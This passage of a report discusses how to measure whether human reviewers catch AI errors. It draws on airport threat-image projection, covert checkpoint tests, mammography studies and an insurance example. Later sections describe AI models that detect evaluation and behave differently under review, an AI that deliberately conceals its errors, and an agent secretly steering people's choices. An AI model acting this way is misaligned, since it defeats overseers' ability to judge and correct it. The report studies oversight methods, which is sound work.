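To find out whether review leads to better results, an organisation could leave some cases unreviewed at random and compare the outcomes, because a count of corrected errors does not measure this. Leaving cases unreviewed is easiest to justify where errors do little harm and can be reversed, or where there are already too few reviewers to read everything. With too few reviewers, some cases will go unread anyway, and a lottery is a fair way to choose them. It would be indefensible, however, to let an agent run a command that a reviewer had recognised as dangerous.

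The comparison can easily include too few cases to detect the effect of review. With arbitration, review reduces bad payments from 986 to 716 per 100,000 approvals. If the insurer investigated 2,000 claims from each group, it would expect to find about 20 bad payments without review and 14 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The insurer would learn more from the same effort by concentrating on the disagreements, as Hooper and colleagues did for medical tests. Where a decision can prevent the outcome from being observed, as bail decisions did in Wisconsin, random assignment also makes part of the comparison possible.

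Some errors emerge only with time, as interval cancers do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a register for research work that AI systems do inside AI companies. For randomly selected outputs, a company would record whether a person reviewed the work, what kind of review it was and how much AI helped with the review. It would also record any defects found later, their severity and how long they took to find. Such a register would need equal follow-up for reviewed and unreviewed work. If staff use the reviewed code more, they will find more of its faults, and review will look less effective than it is.

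### Planted errors

An organisation can plant errors instead of searching for rare ones. Because it knows where the planted errors are, it can measure how many the reviewers catch. Evans and colleagues did this with mammograms, and Anthropic did it with dangerous commands, but airports have the most experience with it.

#### How airports do it

Real bombs and guns almost never appear in the X-ray images of luggage that airport screeners check. Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns whether they caught it, and the employer records the share caught, called the hit rate. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that under European rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and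 pass a test before they can work again.

The projected images are also meant to keep screeners alert by making threats less rare. The hit rate therefore comes from screeners who regularly see planted threats, and may be higher than it would be without them. An employer that planted errors for one month and then stopped could not assume that reviewers would keep catching errors at the same rate.

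At one European airport, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate how realistic 600 of the images were, and they judged 34% to be unrealistic. Sometimes the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and sometimes it was in a place no attacker would choose, such as on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images in which the software had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those in which it was inside a bag.

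Unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues think the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. They still consider the rate useful for comparing screeners, because screeners with higher hit rates also do better in a separate certification test.

The choice of images also affects the hit rate. The US Transportation Security Administration may replace an image that nearly everyone catches with a harder one, and may reassess an image that many people miss in case it is unrealistically difficult, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. A change in the hit rate can therefore come from the images rather than the screeners.

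#### Keeping the tests secret

The TSA also sends testers carrying hidden weapons through checkpoints. Local staff organised many of these tests, and when a contractor repeated them at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than they had in the local tests. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. One small airport had trouble finding testers the screeners would not recognise.

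A later audit by GAO (2019) describes the changes that followed. Testers must now come from outside the airport they test, and a separate team from headquarters repeats some of the tests so that the TSA can compare the results. The agency's inspectors tell the local director only just before they start. They test several checkpoints at once and leave after the first round, because news of the tests spreads quickly. An employer could similarly have someone outside the review team plant the errors at irregular intervals and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

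#### Testing the reviewer or the whole system

In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover teams had smuggled weapons or explosives past TSA screening in 95% of attempts, as Good Morning America later recalled. This failure rate doesn't contradict the 88% hit rate, because the two come from different countries and different kinds of test. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2015) ran undercover tests at eight US airports to assess the whole checkpoint, and found failures of technology and procedure as well as human error. A projected image tests only whether a person looking at a screen notices the weapon.

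The same choice arises with AI. If a monitor passes on 60% of planted flaws and the reviewer catches half of those, a test that plants flaws in the reviewer's queue will show a catch rate of 50%, while one that plants them in the AI's original work will show 30%. Pistillo and colleagues recommend planting flaws across all of the agents' work, with particular attention to the people who are the final check. Researchers have tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting flaws in real transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what those monitors pass on. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers was about users answering permission prompts, which is a different job.

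#### Choosing what to plant, and how much

Errors that are easy to invent for a test may not be the ones that matter. The TSA's risk assessment for 2016 included 20 attack scenarios that used the faster lanes for pre-approved travellers. But GAO found that only one of the 30 scenarios in one of the agency's main testing programmes the next year involved those lanes.

For AI oversight, the best source of realistic errors is probably the AI. The insurer could reuse the errors its investigators found, with names and amounts changed. If it planted only the 300 that the reviewer had caught, the reviewer would look much better than they are. It should also include errors from the agreed claims in proportion to their estimated number, about seven for every three the reviewer caught. It has only 14 errors from agreed claims, so it would have to repeat or adapt them.

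The number of planted errors also matters. Adding 200 to claims that already contain about 1,000 real errors would change the reviewer's work very little. If the claims contained only 10 real errors, adding 200 would make errors 21 times as common, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that the reviewer would then catch a larger share. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found something similar in an AI reviewer, which checked more lines of a financial statement when the researchers told it that errors were more common, though this is not direct evidence about people.

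Planted errors and random checks of agreed cases work best together. Suppose the insurer plants 200 errors and the reviewer catches 110, or 55%, with an interval from about 48% to 62%. In the earlier random check, the estimated share of real errors caught was 30%, and at most 44%. The planted errors were evidently too easy, or the reviewer could tell they were planted. Once the insurer knows the gap between the two rates, it can use planted errors to track monthly changes and repeat the expensive random check only occasionally. This assumes that the gap stays about the same, which the insurer would have to test.

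### Where the analogy with screening is weakest

#### No biopsy settles the truth

In many jobs, the answer treated as correct is another person's judgement. *Beyond accuracy*, for example, counts an AI's classification as correct if it matches a human coder's label, and acknowledges that the labels may be wrong.

Even rare mistakes by the investigators can distort the count of joint misses. If they wrongly marked one valid claim in 200 as an error, they would report about 10 false errors among the 2,000 agreed claims, and only about 4 of the 14 errors they found would be real. Removing the false errors would lower the estimate of joint misses from 686 to about 200 and double the share of AI errors that the reviewer catches, to 60%.

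The remedy takes fairly little work, because a second investigator needs to recheck only the 14 claims and a random sample of the others. If competent investigators still disagree, the study should report results under both readings. If they disagree about most cases, there may be no error rate to measure, and the organisation would do better to ask whether the reviewer makes decisions more consistent or easier to explain.

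#### Outputs are not always yes or no

A reviewer who rewrites two paragraphs of an AI's report can't be counted as either agreeing or disagreeing with it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by looking only at its output, and that they should supervise it while it works.

An organisation could ask a yes-or-no question about a particular kind of harm, such as whether a change to a program opens a security hole. The methods above then apply to that question, though not to the quality of the work as a whole. To measure overall quality, it could send a random half of the reports to a reviewer and have judges grade the final versions of all of them without knowing which were reviewed. For long tasks, it could divide the agent's log into separate actions and treat each as a case, but this would miss harm from a series of actions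 that are each acceptable alone.

Planted flaws can also test people who choose between an AI's proposals. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. To interpret that figure, we would need to know how often people choose the same option when the agent isn't favouring it.

#### A few errors may carry most of the harm

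Screening studies usually count every cancer equally. That is a simplification even in screening, and in other fields it could be badly misleading. Suppose 10 of the 986 bad claims cost £1 million each and the rest cost £500 each. A reviewer who catches 300 bad claims might catch none of the £1 million ones, or might catch six. The reviewer catches 30% of the errors either way, but saves £150,000 in the first case and more than £6 million in the second.

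A random sample is a poor way to find such errors. If all 10 were among the agreed claims, a check of 2,000 would have only a 19% chance of including any of them. The insurer should instead investigate every large claim and report results by severity, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends for defects in AI research. This works only if someone can tell in advance which cases could do great harm. A disaster that has never happened cannot be sampled, and planting a made-up one tests only whether reviewers recognise a kind of disaster that somebody has already thought of.

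#### Models change faster than follow-up

Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, but breast screening studies follow women for two or three years. Even in Aberdeen, where staff paused changes to the mammography machines during the study, the AI flagged 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in earlier research at the same site. De Vries and colleagues think a software update before the study began may be one reason for the increase. They are still waiting for three years of data on interval cancers.

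An organisation can fix the model version while it collects its data, as *Beyond accuracy* advises for comparisons between set-ups, but the result may be out of date by the time it is ready. Verdicts that reviewers recorded without seeing the AI's stay useful for longer, because they do not depend on which AI was in use. The insurer can run a new model on the stored claims and compare its verdicts with the same human ones. If the new model gives a different verdict from the old one on 1,500 claims, the investigators have at most 1,500 new cases to look into.

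Researchers in breast screening often run new AIs on old mammograms. Another inference from screening is that a study of human oversight could test a new model on old cases and reuse the reviewers' judgments. This doesn't work if the reviewers saw the old model's answers. It also doesn't work for agents that act in the world, because a new agent would take different actions and create cases that no reviewer has judged.

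#### An AI may behave differently under review

Unlike mammography software, newer AI models may behave differently when they expect a person to check their work. Pistillo and colleagues point to evidence that models increasingly detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. If an AI makes fewer errors when it expects a review, its record under review will make it look more accurate than it would be alone, and the number of corrections will understate what the reviewer adds.

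Switching the review on and off at random would capture this effect, provided the AI can detect in ordinary use whether a person will check its work. To find out what the AI does when it can't detect this, researchers would have to hide that information from it. There is no good solution for an AI that deliberately conceals its errors from everyone, because the random check would miss many of the same errors as the reviewer, making the estimate of joint misses too low. Giving investigators more time and fuller logs than the reviewer had would help, but nobody could be sure it was enough.

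#### Reviewers do more than catch errors

Human review may also deter wrongdoing. GAO describes airport checkpoints as intended to deter attackers as well as stop them, and people may likewise send an insurer fewer false claims if they expect a person to read them. Comparing reviewed claims with unreviewed ones cannot detect this effect, because the expectation affects both groups. The insurer would have to switch human review on and off for whole branches or regions, and tell customers when it did.

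An organisation may also keep a reviewer so that someone can answer for decisions and hear appeals. Error counts do not measure this benefit, and an organisation may reasonably pay for it, but it does not by itself require the reviewer to read all 100,000 claims. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" when reviewers lack the practical capacity to judge independently. It recommends testing whether they have enough expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from pressure. Reviewers who lack these cannot really answer for the decisions either.

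Reviewers' corrections can also help to train the next model. In the insurance example, investigators find one AI error in about every seven disagreements, compared with one in 143 agreed claims, so the reviewer makes errors much easier to collect. However, a model trained only on the errors that reviewers catch might stop making those errors but continue to make the ones they miss, and the reviewer would then have less to add.
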